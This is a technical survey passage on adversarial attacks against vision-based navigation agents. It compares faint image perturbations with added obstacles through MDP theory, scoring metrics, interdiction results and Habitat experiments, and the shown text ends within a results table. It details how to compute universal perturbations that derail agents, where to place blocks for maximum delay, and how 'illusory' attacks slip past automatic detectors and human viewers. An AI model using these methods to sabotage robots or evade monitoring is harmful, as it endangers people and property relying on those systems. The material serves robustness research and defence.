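# Added obstacles and imperceptible image perturbations as attacks on vision-based navigation agents

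## How a camera-guided agent chooses its way, and where each attack enters

A navigation agent is a robot, vehicle or simulated body that chooses its own movements to reach a goal. Many such agents steer mainly by camera, and an attacker can try to make one stop, crash or get lost in two ways. The first is to alter the images between the camera and the software that reads them, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the agent receives a false picture of an unchanged corridor or street. The second is to put a real object in the agent's path, which changes the scene itself but leaves the camera images accurate.

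Researchers call both added obstacles and imperceptible image perturbations adversarial attacks. The term comes from image classification, where an adversarial example is an input with a small, calculated change that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. Navigation is more complicated because the agent makes up to several hundred decisions in a row, and each one changes what its camera shows next. A test that preserves this feedback is called a closed-loop test. An attack's effect in such a loop depends on how the agent turns images into movements.

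### From image to movement

An indoor delivery robot might have a chair in front of it and a goal two rooms away. At every moment it receives an observation from its sensors, which may not match the true state of the world. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions.

In a modular system, separate programs run in sequence. Perception software estimates from the image how far away things are and which of them are solid. A mapping program adds those estimates to a map, often a grid of free and occupied cells, and locates the robot on it. A global planner searches the map for a route to the goal, and a local planner turns the next metre or so of that route into a movement, in this case a slight turn to avoid the chair.

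Each program relies on the output of the one before it. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) notes that motion planning often relies on a high-quality geometric model of the surroundings, and that the path-following stage usually assumes perfect knowledge of the robot's position. *RVN-Bench* (Lee, Heo and colleagues), a test suite for indoor robots, incidentally shows how a slightly wrong map can cause crashes. To produce examples of good driving, its software takes the true map of a simulated home, thickens every obstacle by a margin wider than the robot's radius, finds the shortest path with A* (a standard search algorithm) and moves the robot along it. To produce examples of crashes, it makes the margin narrower than the radius, and the same planner, still working correctly, can lead the robot into the furniture. For a robot 18 centimetres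 in radius, the two maps can differ by only a few centimetres.

The agent makes local decisions about its next movement and global decisions about its route or intermediate destination. In the modular robot, an engineer can identify the program that makes each kind of decision. A false reading may disturb either kind. For example, a phantom object close by makes the robot swerve, while a doorway wrongly marked as blocked sends it through another room.

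An end-to-end policy uses a single network to turn camera images into actions. The reinforcement-learning agents that Lee and colleagues test, which are trained by trial, error and reward, receive colour images and the position of the goal relative to the robot. At each step they can move forward 25 centimetres, turn left or right 30 degrees, or stop. The network has about 12 million parameters and consists of an image encoder followed by a recurrent section that carries forward information from earlier frames. It contains no explicit map or route to inspect, and it uses the same weights to choose a route and to avoid obstacles.

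This makes attacks on end-to-end agents hard to interpret. An experimenter can see that a perturbed image changed "forward" to "left". If the robot then ends up in the wrong room, it is much harder to tell whether the attack changed anything like a choice of route or whether thirty small errors added up. The loop can also correct errors, since the agent can undo a wrong turn of 30 degrees with a single turn back if the next image is good.

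### Three tasks and how researchers score them

Most experiments use one of three tasks. In point-goal navigation, the agent gets the coordinates of its destination. In object-goal navigation, it gets a type of object, such as "bed", and has to find one. In vision-and-language navigation, it follows directions such as "walk out of the bedroom and wait in front of the couch".

What an attacker can disrupt depends on the task. A point-goal agent learns the direction of its goal through a separate channel, which image noise does not affect. An object-goal agent has to recognise its goal by sight, so false images can disrupt its search as well as its steering. In the common form of the directions task, described in *Towards Deviation-Robust Agent Navigation via Perturbation-Aware Contrastive Learning* (Lin, Long and colleagues, 2024), the agent looks at a panorama of 36 views and picks a neighbouring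 point in a fixed graph instead of steering. The usual setup assumes free movement between connected points, so it cannot represent a box on the floor. Lin and colleagues therefore represent obstacles by deleting the link the agent was about to take, provided the goal stays reachable. The deleted link blocks the agent's way, but nothing in the image shows an obstacle.

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal. Anderson and colleagues recommend that the agent must also declare that it has arrived, so that passing the goal by chance doesn't count as success. The required distance from the goal varies widely. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) requires the agent to stop within 0.36 metres of the point, while *Stubborn* (2022) requires it to stop within 1 metre of the object. The usual limit in the directions task is 3 metres,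 according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026). That survey also gives a more lenient score, which counts an episode as a success if the agent came within range at any time. Comparing the two scores is useful for studying attacks because it separates agents that never reached the goal from agents that reached it but failed to stop.

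Success alone does not distinguish a direct walk from a tour of the building. Anderson and colleagues proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL, for that purpose:

$$\text{SPL} = \operatorname{mean}_{k}\left[\, s_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{L_k}{P_k}\right)\right]$$

The mean is taken over all episodes $k$, where $s_k$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $L_k$ is the length of the shortest path and $P_k$ is the length of the path the agent took. For example, an agent might run four episodes, each with a shortest path of 10 metres, and reach the goal in three of them, after 10, 12.5 and 20 metres. Its success rate is 0.75. The episodes contribute 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, so the SPL is 2.3 divided by 4, or 0.575. If an added box lengthens the 10-metre run to 12.5 metres, the success rate stays at 0.75 but the SPL drops to 0.525, provided the scorer still uses the shortest path from before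 the box was added.

*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that SPL does not penalise turning in place. An image perturbation could therefore make a robot spin for a hundred steps without changing the score, as long as the robot still arrived before the step limit (500 in many tests). The same paper warns against comparing SPL across sets of episodes with very different path lengths, because the same detour lowers the score more when the shortest path is short. The shortest path is also an unfair reference for tasks that require search, because, as *StopWatch* (2026) objects, it presupposes knowledge of where the goal is. *StopWatch* adds a version of SPL that uses the path of an exploring expert instead.

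Neither score counts collisions. Anderson and colleagues mention contact with obstacles only as one of several optional measures, and Lee and colleagues report that two well-known benchmarks, the Habitat Challenge and GOAT-Bench, do not account for collisions at all. A third, HabiCrowd, counts collisions with pedestrians but not with walls or furniture. An agent in such a test can drive into an added box, stop, turn and continue to the goal. Blocked steps add little or nothing to the path length, so the results may show a slightly longer route, or no effect at all, even though a real robot would have had an accident.

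In *RVN-Bench*, an episode ends at the first collision, which the simulator registers when the robot moves less far than its forward command should have taken it. Agents trained with DD-PPO, a method that was nearly perfect in earlier tests without collisions, reached the first goal in 88.6 percent of test episodes and had 8.7 collisions per kilometre. The paper's running text gives 92.8 percent, but its results table lists that figure for a version with added depth estimates. The comparison with the earlier tests is loose because the scenes also differ. These collisions happened without any attack, so an experiment with added obstacles needs a baseline of this kind before researchers can attribute a crash to the attacker.

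### Where the attacks enter

An image perturbation enters between the camera and the perception software or, in an end-to-end agent, before the first layer of the network. The later stages work normally but on incorrect input. An appearance attack enters earlier, in front of the lens, by changing how something in the scene looks with a patch, a texture or a light. As the robot moves, a patch on a wall appears to grow and tilt, then leaves the frame, whereas a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern added to every frame, stays on the same pixels.

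An added obstacle appears in the camera image and also takes up floor space, so the command to go forward no longer has the same result. A robot would hit it even with its camera off. The obstacle can also delay a modular robot whose programs all work correctly, if the robot maps it accurately and its global planner chooses a longer route.

An attacker needs to reach the point of entry and may also need to know something about the model. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual scale for that knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. In between, an attacker with partial knowledge builds a substitute model, works out the attack on that, and hopes it also works on the target model.

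The least practical part of an image perturbation attack seems to be getting the perturbation into the agent's input. One route is to intercept camera data before the operating system processes it, an attack listed in *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). However, an attacker who controls that route could often replace the whole image, so the main reason left to keep the change small is to avoid detection by a person or program checking the images. Ilahi and colleagues observe that in applications like autonomous driving, an attacker may have no direct access to the sensors and can then only alter the surroundings. Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Attack*, study universal perturbations because they consider it impractical to break into an agent and compute new noise at every step. They suggest that a patch stuck on the sensor could produce such a perturbation,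 but their experiments only add the pattern to frames in a simulator.

An attacker needs only physical access to the site to put a patch on a wall or a box on the floor. Designing an effective patch usually requires a model to optimise it against. A box requires much less preparation, although the attacker may need to know the map or the planner to find the spot where it does the most harm.

### Data or world, visible or not, blocking or not

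These attacks differ in whether they change the data or the world, whether a person can notice the change, and whether it blocks the way. A digital change can be visible and a physical one need not be an obstacle, but discussions tend to merge these distinctions and assume that digital changes are invisible and physical ones are obstacles.

| | Data or world? | Can a person notice it? | Does it block the way? |
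|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Data | Meant to escape notice; only someone viewing the camera feed has the chance | No |
| Printed patch on a wall | World | Yes, though it may pass for a poster | No |
| Cardboard box in a corridor | World | Yes, though it may look harmless | Yes, unless the robot can get round it or push it aside |

The same patch counts as a change to the data if an experimenter pastes it into the frames with software, as many do. A sticker on the lens would change the world but affect the image much as a universal perturbation does. A clean pane of glass across a corridor blocks the way and is hard to see.

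The middle column also depends on who is looking. A bystander in the corridor can see the box and the patch but cannot see pixel noise, however strong. Noise has to be faint only if someone watches the feed or reviews the recording, and a robot working alone may have no one doing either.

Researchers usually report a number to show that a perturbation is faint. If $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th of $d$ pixel values, one common measure is the largest single change, $\max_i|\delta_i|$. Another is the root-mean-square change, $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, which averages over the whole image and so is a poor guide to the change at any one spot. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels with values from 0 to 255, a root-mean-square change of 0.5 could mean half a brightness level everywhere, which nobody is likely to see, or a change of 128 levels in all three colours of a single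 pixel and no change elsewhere.

Ying and colleagues use a root-mean-square change of 0.5 for colour images and 0.03 for depth images, without stating the scale of the pixel values. If the colour values run from 0 to 255, 0.5 is about a five-hundredth of the range, but if they run from 0 to 1, it is half the range and would badly damage the picture. The depth figure is ambiguous too, and if 1 stands for ten metres, 0.03 is an error of thirty centimetres. It also isn't clear what "imperceptible" means for depth images, which people rarely look at. In video, a fixed pattern may be noticeable as the scene moves behind it, like dirt on a windscreen, even if a still frame looks clean.

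Showing people the footage and asking whether they notice the perturbations would directly test whether they are imperceptible, but Ying and colleagues report no such test. Wang, Hu and Mu (2025), in *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, a survey of the field, write that humans usually cannot detect these disturbances, but they cite no source. The numbers support describing the perturbations only as "intended to be imperceptible".

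### How surveys sort the attacks

Wang and colleagues divide attacks into physical ones, which come from the environment, and model-based ones, which are mostly hidden triggers and malicious instructions for language models. They list the universal perturbation of Ying and colleagues as a physical attack and call its technique "2D-patch", although the same row describes a constant perturbation applied to each input frame. The table's physical attacks therefore include one that nobody had carried out physically. Li and colleagues distinguish digital attacks, which change pixel values, from physical ones, which manipulate real-world signals such as road signs. However, their table lists a well-known patch attack as digital, even though patches can be printed and carried.

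Ilahi and colleagues classify attacks differently, by which part of the learning problem the attacker touches: the state, the action, the reward or the model. They put both noise added to observations and obstacles added to a path-finding map under the state, with the obstacles in a subsection on manipulating the environment. This is defensible, since the position of obstacles is part of the state of the world, but it groups false observations of a corridor with physical changes to it. The scheme has no better class for obstacles. Ilahi and colleagues list the transition rule, which determines where each action leads, among the components of a decision problem, but they don't give it its own class. A box on the floor changes that rule, while pixel noise does not. Some path-finding papers use separate terms for the two attacks, calling changes too small to see "implicit" adversarial examples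 and added obstacles "dominant" ones.

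## What theory says about false images and changed worlds

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of repeated choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and a transition rule $p(s'\mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Adding a box to the environment changes this rule, but pixel noise does not. The probability depends only on the present state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect by following it from that state. For a robot in a corridor, the state might be its position and the reward might be minus one per step, so the shortest route has the highest value.

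### Two changes to one model

In this model the two attacks alter different terms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{no attack:}\quad & a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t), & s_{t+1}&\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\\
\text{image perturbation:}\quad & a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid \nu(s_t)), & s_{t+1}&\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\\
\text{added obstacle:}\quad & a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t), & s_{t+1}&\sim p'(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)
\end{aligned}
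$$

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial MDP, the model for false observations. The attacker's function $\nu$ replaces the true state $s$ with a false one from an allowed set $B(s)$, usually states close to the true one. The policy $\pi$ chooses its action based on the false state, but the action takes effect in the true state. The paper's example is a car that misjudges its position, plans a sensible route from the wrong place and hits a wall. The universal perturbation of Ying and colleagues is a special case of this model.

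An added obstacle leaves the observation accurate but changes the transition rule from $p$ to $p'$. The two rules differ only around the obstacle, where "forward" now leaves the robot in place.

Both models simplify by treating an observation as a complete description of the state, when a camera image shows only part of a building. The obstacle model also leaves out the possibility that a network misreads an accurate image, which may happen when a real box appears in the image and the network has never seen one like it.

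### The worst false observation

If the policy is fixed, finding the strongest attack on it is an MDP in its own right. The attacker's actions are the false states, and the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues prove that a strongest attack exists, needs no randomness and satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma \tilde V(s')\right].$$

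The false state $\hat s$ appears only in the policy. If there are few enough states to list, repeating this calculation until the values converge gives the agent's value under the worst attack.

The agent's problem is harder than the attacker's. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is best from every state, but Zhang and colleagues show that a state-adversarial MDP may have no policy that is best from every state, even if the agent can choose actions at random. Their example has three states and two actions. In each state, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. The right action in state 1 is the wrong one in states 2 and 3. With a discount factor of 0.99, always choosing correctly is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from every state. However, the attacker may show the agent any state in place of the true one. Showing state 2 in place of state 1, and state 1 in place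 of states 2 and 3, makes this agent choose wrongly every time and reduces the value to 0. An agent that ignores its observations and tosses a coin gets 50 from every state. An agent that always takes the first action gets 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1, so neither of these two policies is best from every state.

To get 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must always take the first action there. If it has any chance of taking the second action on seeing state 1, the attacker can show it state 1 and lower its value. So it must also take the first action on seeing state 1, which earns nothing when it really is in state 1. The agent can therefore do better from state 1 only by accepting less than 100 from state 2 or 3.

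This matters less for navigation, because the success rate already averages over starting points. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves that, for several agents acting at once, a best policy does exist if the aim is to maximize the worst-case value averaged over starting states.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, prove that if false observations never change which action is best, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best one under attack. They argue that exceptions to this condition are rare. The condition seems reasonable for faint pixel noise, since a noisy image of a corridor still looks like the same corridor. It is a less safe assumption in a building with two nearly identical junctions that require opposite turns. The paper's experiments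 use video games and simulated walking bodies, not navigation. The theorem also describes an ideal policy, not the networks people train. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of those networks partly to training that keeps the average error in estimated values small, when robustness requires the largest error to be small.

Zhang and colleagues also show that an attack can reduce the agent's value by at most a constant times the largest change that any allowed false state makes to its action probabilities. The constant is $2\left[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right]$ times the largest reward, or 19,802 times the largest reward at a discount factor of 0.99. The value in the three-state example can't exceed 100, so the bound rules out a total loss there only if the attack shifts the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. The bound explains why stable action probabilities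 help, but it is far too loose to certify a robot.

All these policies react only to the current observation, but memory can help. Once the attacker's rule is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, as *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) explains, and each altered observation gives it only partial information about the true state. The best policies for such problems typically depend on the history, according to *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). For example, a robot that has just driven three metres down a corridor has reason to doubt an image that puts it back at the entrance.

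The theory of robust MDPs covers changed transitions. In a robust MDP, an opponent picks the transition rule from a set of possible ones. If the opponent can alter the transitions for each state-action pair independently, there is an optimal robust policy that uses no randomness or memory and can be computed efficiently. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) credits this result to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui.

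An attacker with three boxes doesn't fit that condition, because a box placed in one corridor can't also be used in another. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that without any condition on the set of rules, even working out the worst case for a given policy is NP-hard. This means that no known method keeps the running time manageable as the problem grows. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example with linked uncertainties in which a policy that changes over time does better than every policy that doesn't. The same can happen in a building, because a robot that has found the attacker's only box in one corridor can treat the other corridor as clear.

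### What a box costs even a perfect planner

Adding static obstacles can never shorten the shortest route, because every route that is open after the attack was also open before it. This assumes that the robot moves as commanded. If it sometimes slips, a barrier beside a staircase could help by preventing a fall. The path an agent actually takes can still get shorter, for example if a box closes off a dead end that the agent would otherwise have searched.

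Let $L$ be the length of the shortest route before the attack, $L'$ the length of the shortest route afterwards and $P$ the length of the path the agent takes. The extra distance then splits into two parts:

$$P-L=\underbrace{(L'-L)}_{\text{unavoidable detour}}+\underbrace{(P-L')}_{\text{agent's excess}}$$

Even a planner with a complete and correct map would have to make the unavoidable detour. As with collisions, a run without the attack shows how much of the excess would have occurred anyway. If the boxes block every route to the goal, $L'$ is infinite and the split no longer applies.

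For example, a building might have two corridors from the start to the goal, one 10 steps long and the other 14, which meet only at their ends. An attacker blocks the short corridor 6 steps in. If the agent sees the block from the start, it takes the long corridor and arrives after 14 steps. If it finds the block only on reaching it, it walks 6 steps in, 6 steps back and 14 steps through the long corridor, for a total of 26. That is 16 steps more than the unblocked route, of which 4 are unavoidable and 12 are excess. The excess need not be a mistake, since an agent that couldn't see the block and had no reason to expect one was right to try the short corridor first.

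With an image perturbation, $L'$ equals $L$, so the unavoidable detour is zero. Ying and colleagues note that an agent under constant perturbation behaves exactly like an undisturbed agent with a different policy in the original world. The best route still exists, but the agent may no longer have the information to find it. If the attacker can make the entrances to the two corridors look identical, even a perfect reasoner has to guess and walks 12 steps on average instead of 10. The formula counts those 2 extra steps as excess, although no policy that depends on the images could avoid them.

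### Errors that pass and errors that persist

Suppose there is no block in the building, but a perturbation reverses each of the agent's steps with probability 0.2. The agent then gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 steps per move on average, so it needs about 10/0.6 = 16.7 moves to reach a goal 10 steps away, ignoring the walls at the ends of the corridor. (A wall behind the starting point reduces this to about 16.1.) At a probability of 0.4, the agent needs about 50 moves. The number grows without limit as the probability approaches one half, and the agent never arrives if the perturbation reverses every step.

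The harm from an error depends on more than how long it lasts. A false "blocked" reading at the junction, even for a single frame, can send the agent down the long corridor, adding 4 steps to its route. Once the agent is two steps in, turning back no longer saves any distance, so correct images from then on don't help. A modular robot can also prolong a brief error if it records the false obstacle on its map and doesn't check it again.

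Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker's false reading depends only on the current state. Against such an attacker, an agent without memory or randomness can get stuck in a loop. When it returns to a place, it receives the same false reading and makes the same choice, so if it always moves as commanded, it repeats the loop forever. A record of past positions or an occasional random move can break the loop.

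Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, calculate how much error in the sensor model a policy can tolerate before its value drops below a chosen threshold. They distinguish "sticky" errors, which are fixed for all time, from errors that can change with the agent's history. An attacker who can vary the errors can also keep them constant, so varying errors are at least as harmful in the worst case. Their method takes polynomial time for varying errors and up to exponential time for sticky ones. A persistent error is worse than the random reversals in the corridor, but not worse than errors an attacker can time at will. An attacker using a universal perturbation cannot control the timing of the errors once the pattern is in place.

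### Which map to use for SPL

SPL divides the length of the shortest path by the length of the path taken, so with an added obstacle the scorer has to choose between $L$ and $L'$ for the shortest path. In the corridor example, this choice changes the results as follows.

| What happens | Steps | SPL, original map | SPL, altered map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, seen from the start | 14 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
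| Block, met 6 steps in | 26 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| No block, false "blocked" reading at the junction | 14 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| No block, every step reversed | never arrives | 0 | 0 |

The score based on the original map measures the attack's total effect, which matters to a building manager whose deliveries are late. The score based on the altered map measures how well the agent coped with the changed building, so it is better for comparing two agents or judging a defence. The two scores are related by $L/P=(L/L')\times(L'/P)$, or 0.38 = 0.71 × 0.54 for the 26-step trip. The attacker causes the factor of 0.71 regardless of what the agent does, and the factor of 0.54 reflects the late discovery.

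An agent that detours around a real block and one that detours around a falsely perceived block both walk 14 steps and score 0.71 on the original map. Only scoring on the altered map distinguishes them, because the first agent made the best possible choice and the second didn't. An experiment that compares boxes with pixel noise using only the original map would therefore penalize the agent for detours that no agent could avoid. If the boxes cut off the goal, the altered map has no path to it, and the experimenter should report those episodes separately.

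### Choosing where to block

With one block and two corridors, an attacker has only one sensible choice. In a larger building, choosing what to block becomes a problem known as shortest-path interdiction. In its usual form, according to *The two player shortest path network interdiction problem* (2020), one player looks for the shortest path through a network, and an interdictor with a limited budget removes links to make that path as long as possible. A box in a grid map removes a node (a cell) instead of a link. Researchers have paid less attention to removing nodes, according to *Maximum Shortest Path Interdiction Problem by Upgrading Nodes on Trees* (2025).

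*Interdiction Problems on Planar Graphs* (2013) reports in its review of earlier work that interdiction by removing links is NP-hard on general directed networks, as is approximating the best answer within any factor smaller than 2. According to the same review, the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the interdictor has a separate budget at each node. Robust MDPs are likewise easy to handle when the changes at each place are independent, but hard when the changes share a budget. An attacker might also want to send the agent along a particular route, perhaps past a particular door. *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges* (2022) shows that choosing which links to remove for this purpose is hard even to approximate closely.

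These results offer little protection to any one building, because they describe how the attacker's computation grows in the worst case. An attacker with a single box can try every cell on the map and recompute the shortest route each time. *Interdiction Problems on Planar Graphs* also mentions a method by Israeli and Wood that efficiently solved interdiction on networks of up to a few thousand nodes.

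In interdiction, the path-finder knows which links are gone, so only the unavoidable detour counts. A block one step into the short corridor therefore counts the same as a block nine steps in, because the shortest route is 14 steps either way. But an agent that finds the block only on reaching it would walk 16 steps in the first case and 32 in the second. To exploit late discovery, an attacker needs to know what the agent can see as well as where it can go.

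### Finding the block on arrival

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced the Canadian traveller problem in 1991 to study the late discovery of blockages. The traveller has a map on which up to $k$ links may be blocked, but learns that a link is blocked only on reaching one end of it. The goal always stays reachable. In *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids*, Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko (2026) measure a strategy by its competitive ratio, the distance walked divided by the distance the traveller would have walked knowing all the blockages. This ratio is $P/L'$, the inverse of a successful episode's SPL on the altered map, and it is 1.86 for the 26-step trip.

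Westphal proved that any strategy without randomness has a worst-case ratio of at least $2k+1$. If the traveller has $k+1$ separate corridors of equal length, there may be a block at the far end of every corridor except the last one tried, which forces $k$ round trips before the final one-way trip. With one block and two corridors, the ratio is 3, and a traveller on any ring-shaped network can keep to that limit. Random choices can help, but no randomized strategy can guarantee an expected ratio below $k+1$, according to *Canadian Traveller Problems in Temporal Graphs* (2024). The same paper reports that Bar-Noy and Schieber found the problem solvable in polynomial time for a fixed number of blocks and PSPACE-complete when that number can grow, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP.

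When many modular robots meet a block, they add it to the map and take the shortest route from where they are. Chernyshev and colleagues call this strategy greedy and show how an attacker can exploit it on a square grid. The start and goal are three steps apart, with a wall of blocked links between them. Each time the traveller finds a block, the shortest remaining route seems to be one row further up, where there is another block. With $k$ blocked links, the traveller walks $2k+1$ steps, so 22 blocked links lead to a walk of 45 steps, although a route of 5 steps was open in the other direction. Greedy replanning does much better when there are few blocks compared with the distance to the goal, and an earlier result they cite gives it a ratio of 3 in that case.

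Their own strategy limits how far the traveller can explore and doubles that limit after each failure, so that the traveller doesn't keep going in one direction. Its ratio grows only with $\sqrt{k}$, and they prove that no strategy without randomness can improve on that rate. The guarantee holds only for grids without large holes. Most floor plans have large holes because of their thick walls and closed rooms, and on such grids the worst case again grows in proportion to $k$.

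A camera usually shows a box well before the robot reaches it, so these figures apply best to blocks round a corner or behind a door. The traveller also starts with a map that is correct except for the blocks. A learned agent in an unfamiliar building has no such map, so exploring would cause some of its excess even if nobody had added obstacles.

### Detecting false images over time

A perturbation can be faint in every frame and still make the frames contradict each other. If the doorway ahead seems to recede as the robot drives forward, something is wrong, even if each image looks clean. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies whether an attacker can avoid such contradictions. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the attack changes the probability distribution over sequences of observations and actions. The divergence is zero only when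 the distributions with and without the attack are identical, in which case no test based on the agent's observations and actions can detect the attack better than guessing.

Staying hidden makes the attack weaker. In the paper's simplest example, the world starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and the agent has to choose the action that suits the state. Without an attack, its expected reward is 1. An attacker who always shows the agent the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the agent then sees A two thirds of the time instead of one third, which reveals the attack over many episodes. An attacker who shows the wrong state every time in A but only half the time in B preserves the expected frequencies and leaves the agent with an expected reward of 1/6.

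For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues choose a false starting state and use the true laws of motion to compute what the agent would see from there, given the actions it actually takes. They tested this method, and a learned version that permits slight inconsistencies, on four standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. An automatic detector set to a 3 percent false alarm rate caught nearly all ordinary attacks but rarely caught the learned illusory attacks. Ten people watched videos of two of the tasks and judged illusory attacks unsuspicious almost as often as normal runs. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

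The tasks have at most 17 state variables and no camera images. To do the same to a navigation agent, an attacker would have to generate a convincing view of the wrong corridor and update it with every movement, which is far more than adding faint noise. The wheel sensor and bumper readings would also have to match that view. A universal perturbation can't adapt to the robot's movements, so any consistency over time comes from luck or from how the attacker designed the pattern in advance.

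In the corridor example, an agent whose every step goes the wrong way could notice the contradiction after a few moves. An agent that receives a false "blocked" reading at the junction may never notice the error, because it takes the other corridor and never sees the place where the block should have been. A real box creates no contradiction, because the images are true and change as they should when the agent moves. Comparing the images with an older map would reveal the box, but it would also flag every moved chair.

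## Simulated agents whose images are altered

Researchers attacked game-playing policies before they turned to navigation. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) trained networks to play four Atari games from the screen image, then altered every image with the fast gradient sign method. This method computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would push the network away from its preferred action, then shifts each pixel in that direction by the same small amount. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. An ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 levels, about 0.004 apart, so rounding would erase a shift that small. At this strength, the attack works only if the attacker can directly change the numbers the network reads. Perturbations computed on one network also harmed other networks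 trained on the same game, but less so when the attacker knew less about the target.

*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared this kind of noise with random noise in the game Pong. Random noise made little difference up to 0.02 and ruined the agent's play at 0.05, while crafted noise succeeded at far lower levels. Computing a perturbation only every tenth frame and reusing it in the frames between worked as well as computing a new one each time. This was an early sign that a perturbation does not have to match the exact frame it is applied to.

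### One pattern for every frame

Ying and colleagues attacked navigation agents with a universal perturbation $\delta$, which is the same in every state. In state $s$ the agent sees $s+\delta$ and chooses its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid s+\delta)$.

The ordinary way to compute such a pattern comes from image classification. The attacker runs the undisturbed agent, collects its frames and looks for the pattern that makes the agent least likely, on average, to take the action it would otherwise prefer:

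$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\left[\pi(a^*(s)\mid s+\delta)\right]$$

Here $a^*(s)$ is the preferred action in state $s$, $d^\pi$ describes how often the undisturbed agent visits each state, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the pattern. Ying and colleagues object that this treats the frames as independent samples. Once the pattern turns the agent the wrong way, the agent sees places that the undisturbed agent never visited, so the collected frames may not include them. The average also gives every frame the same weight, although a wrong turn in the middle of an empty room may add only a step or two, while one at a doorway may make the agent fail the episode.

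Their alternative is to minimise the total discounted reward $J_\delta$ that the disturbed agent can expect. They prove that its gradient, the direction in which changing the pattern raises the reward fastest, is

$$\nabla_\delta J_\delta=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb E_{s\sim d_\delta,\ a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s+\delta)}\left[Q_\delta(s,a)\,\nabla_\delta\log\pi(a\mid s+\delta)\right].$$

The states now come from $d_\delta$, the distribution of states the disturbed agent visits. The last factor gives the change to the pattern that would make action $a$ more likely. The weight $Q_\delta(s,a)$ is the discounted reward the disturbed agent can expect after taking $a$ in $s$, so actions with higher expected reward count for more. The attacker moves the pattern in the opposite direction, which makes those actions less likely.

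The proof uses the standard reinforcement learning formula for improving a policy, with the pattern in place of the network's weights and the sign reversed. The formula applies because the disturbed agent is equivalent to an undisturbed one with a different policy. The attack is white-box because the attacker must differentiate the victim's network, but it doesn't require differentiating the simulator. The theorem assumes that the policy uses only the current frame. For a network with memory, the calculation would have to account for how the pattern in earlier frames affects the current action.

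The attacker doesn't know $d_\delta$ or $Q_\delta$ in advance, so it estimates them by running the agent with the current pattern, then updates the pattern and repeats. Ying and colleagues offer two versions. The reward-based version weights each step by the discounted reward that followed it in that run, or by the victim's own estimate of future reward. The goal-based version assumes that the attacker can see only whether the agent reached the goal. It gives step $t$ of a successful $T$-step run the weight $\gamma^{T-t}$, and gives every step of a failed run zero. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the first step of a successful 100-step run would count about 0.37 times as much as the last.

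The goal-based weights are less noisy, but if every sampled run fails, all weights are zero and the pattern stops changing. Both versions start from a blank pattern and rescale it to the permitted size only at the end, so during the computation the agent may face a weaker or stronger disturbance than in the test.

### What the Habitat results support

Ying and colleagues attacked published point-goal agents for the simulator Habitat. The agents were trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, and received either colour or depth images. The researchers computed each pattern from only 5 runs. They tested it on 100 episodes in Habitat's own test scenes and on two collections of scanned buildings, with 994 episodes in Gibson and 495 in Matterport3D. Each episode allowed up to 500 actions. The success rates were as follows.

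| Input and scenes | No attack | Ordinary pattern | Reward-based | Goal-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, Habitat test | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Colour, Gibson | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Colour, Matterport3D | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
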